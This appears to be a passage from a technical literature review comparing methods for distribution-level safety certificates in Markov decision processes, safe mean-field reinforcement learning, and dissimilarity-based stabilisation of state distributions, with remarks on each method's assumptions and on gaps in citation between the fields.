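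In the experiments, the certificate is valid for the true model in all seven MDPs, although the condition Bη < 1 holds in only four. The most extreme case has 100 states and one rare transition that raises B to 10,667. With η = 0.01, Bη is over 100, yet V still falls by at least 0.958 at every state, so the condition is far from necessary. The experiments use no samples. Akshay and colleagues changed each model's probabilities by hand to obtain a "true" model, so the results cover one error pattern per model and not the worst pattern of the same size. They name reach-avoidance and full LTL as future work.

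### Learning with limits on the whole population

Distribution-level guarantees for unknown models also exist in mean-field reinforcement learning, which replaces a large group of identical agents with an infinite population. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAFE-M³-UCRL, an algorithm for problems in which the population distribution must stay in a safe set at every step. For example, a ride-hailing company may have to keep some vehicles in every district while sending most of them where demand is high.

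After each fixed-length episode, the algorithm fits a model of the transitions and of its own uncertainty. It then chooses a policy that collects a high reward while keeping the predicted distribution far enough inside the safe set to allow for errors in the model. The calculation for "always fast" uses a similar margin, but here the margin affects which policy the algorithm chooses. The policy may depend on an agent's state and on the population distribution, as in a distributionally memoryless policy, and it may also change with the time step.

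The model is more general than a distribution transformer in that an agent's next state may depend on where the other agents are. It can therefore describe traffic jams, whereas in the MDPs of Akshay and colleagues a crowded cell does not slow anybody down. The safe set is also more flexible, since it can be defined by a minimum entropy for the population, which prevents crowding, or by a maximum distance from a reference distribution.

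The safety guarantee holds with high probability if the true transition function always lies within the model's uncertainty range, which is a strong assumption for neural networks. The guarantee also covers only an episode of fixed length, so it avoids the difficulty of guaranteeing safety forever. Jusup and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated swarm and on a vehicle repositioning simulation based on trajectory data from Shenzhen. The algorithm produces a policy but no certificate that somebody else can check.

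Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, come closer to certificates. They want the state distribution to approach a target distribution and stay near it, in systems with continuous states and actions. They describe each distribution by a finite list of parameters ω, such as a mean and a variance, and look for a function W that measures the distance from the target parameters ω*. For a policy learned from an approximate model, the certificate has the form

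W(next ω) − W(ω) ≤ −σ(distance from ω to ω*) + Δ,

where σ is an increasing function that is 0 at distance 0, and Δ bounds the errors from learning and estimation. As long as σ exceeds Δ, W falls. If σ is half the distance and Δ is 0.05, for example, the certificate guarantees progress until the distance is 0.1 and nothing closer than that. Only if the errors vanish, or shrink fast enough near the target, does the distribution provably converge to it.

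Two restrictions separate this from the swarm problem. The policy chooses one action for the whole distribution, so it cannot make the robots in one cell wait while those in another move. The parameters describe the distributions exactly only in special cases, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise. Shen and colleagues calculated the error terms for a simple linear example. They also trained policies for the simulated robot HalfCheetah. Using the estimated distribution improved control of its speed, but they did not establish certificates for these policies.

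Some methods for single runs handle a range of possible transition probabilities. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe an earlier method that maximises the worst-case probability of satisfying an LTL formula over all the transition probabilities the model allows. The distributional certificates from 2023 to 2025 take exact probabilities as input. Extending them to ranges looks feasible, and someone may already have published a way to do it.

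These research areas have had little contact. The 2024 paper on distributional reach-avoidance by Akshay and colleagues cites neither LCRL nor mean-field reinforcement learning. Jusup and colleagues review mean-field control and safe reinforcement learning, but not the verification of MDPs as distribution transformers. The comparison table by Shen and colleagues lists eight related approaches, including mean-field control, but not distributional certificates for finite MDPs. The October 2026 paper by Akshay and colleagues connects more of this work than the others do. It cites the 2023 and 2024 distributional certificates and several papers on reinforcement learning with LTL, including those by Yang, Le and Palasamudram, but not LCRL.
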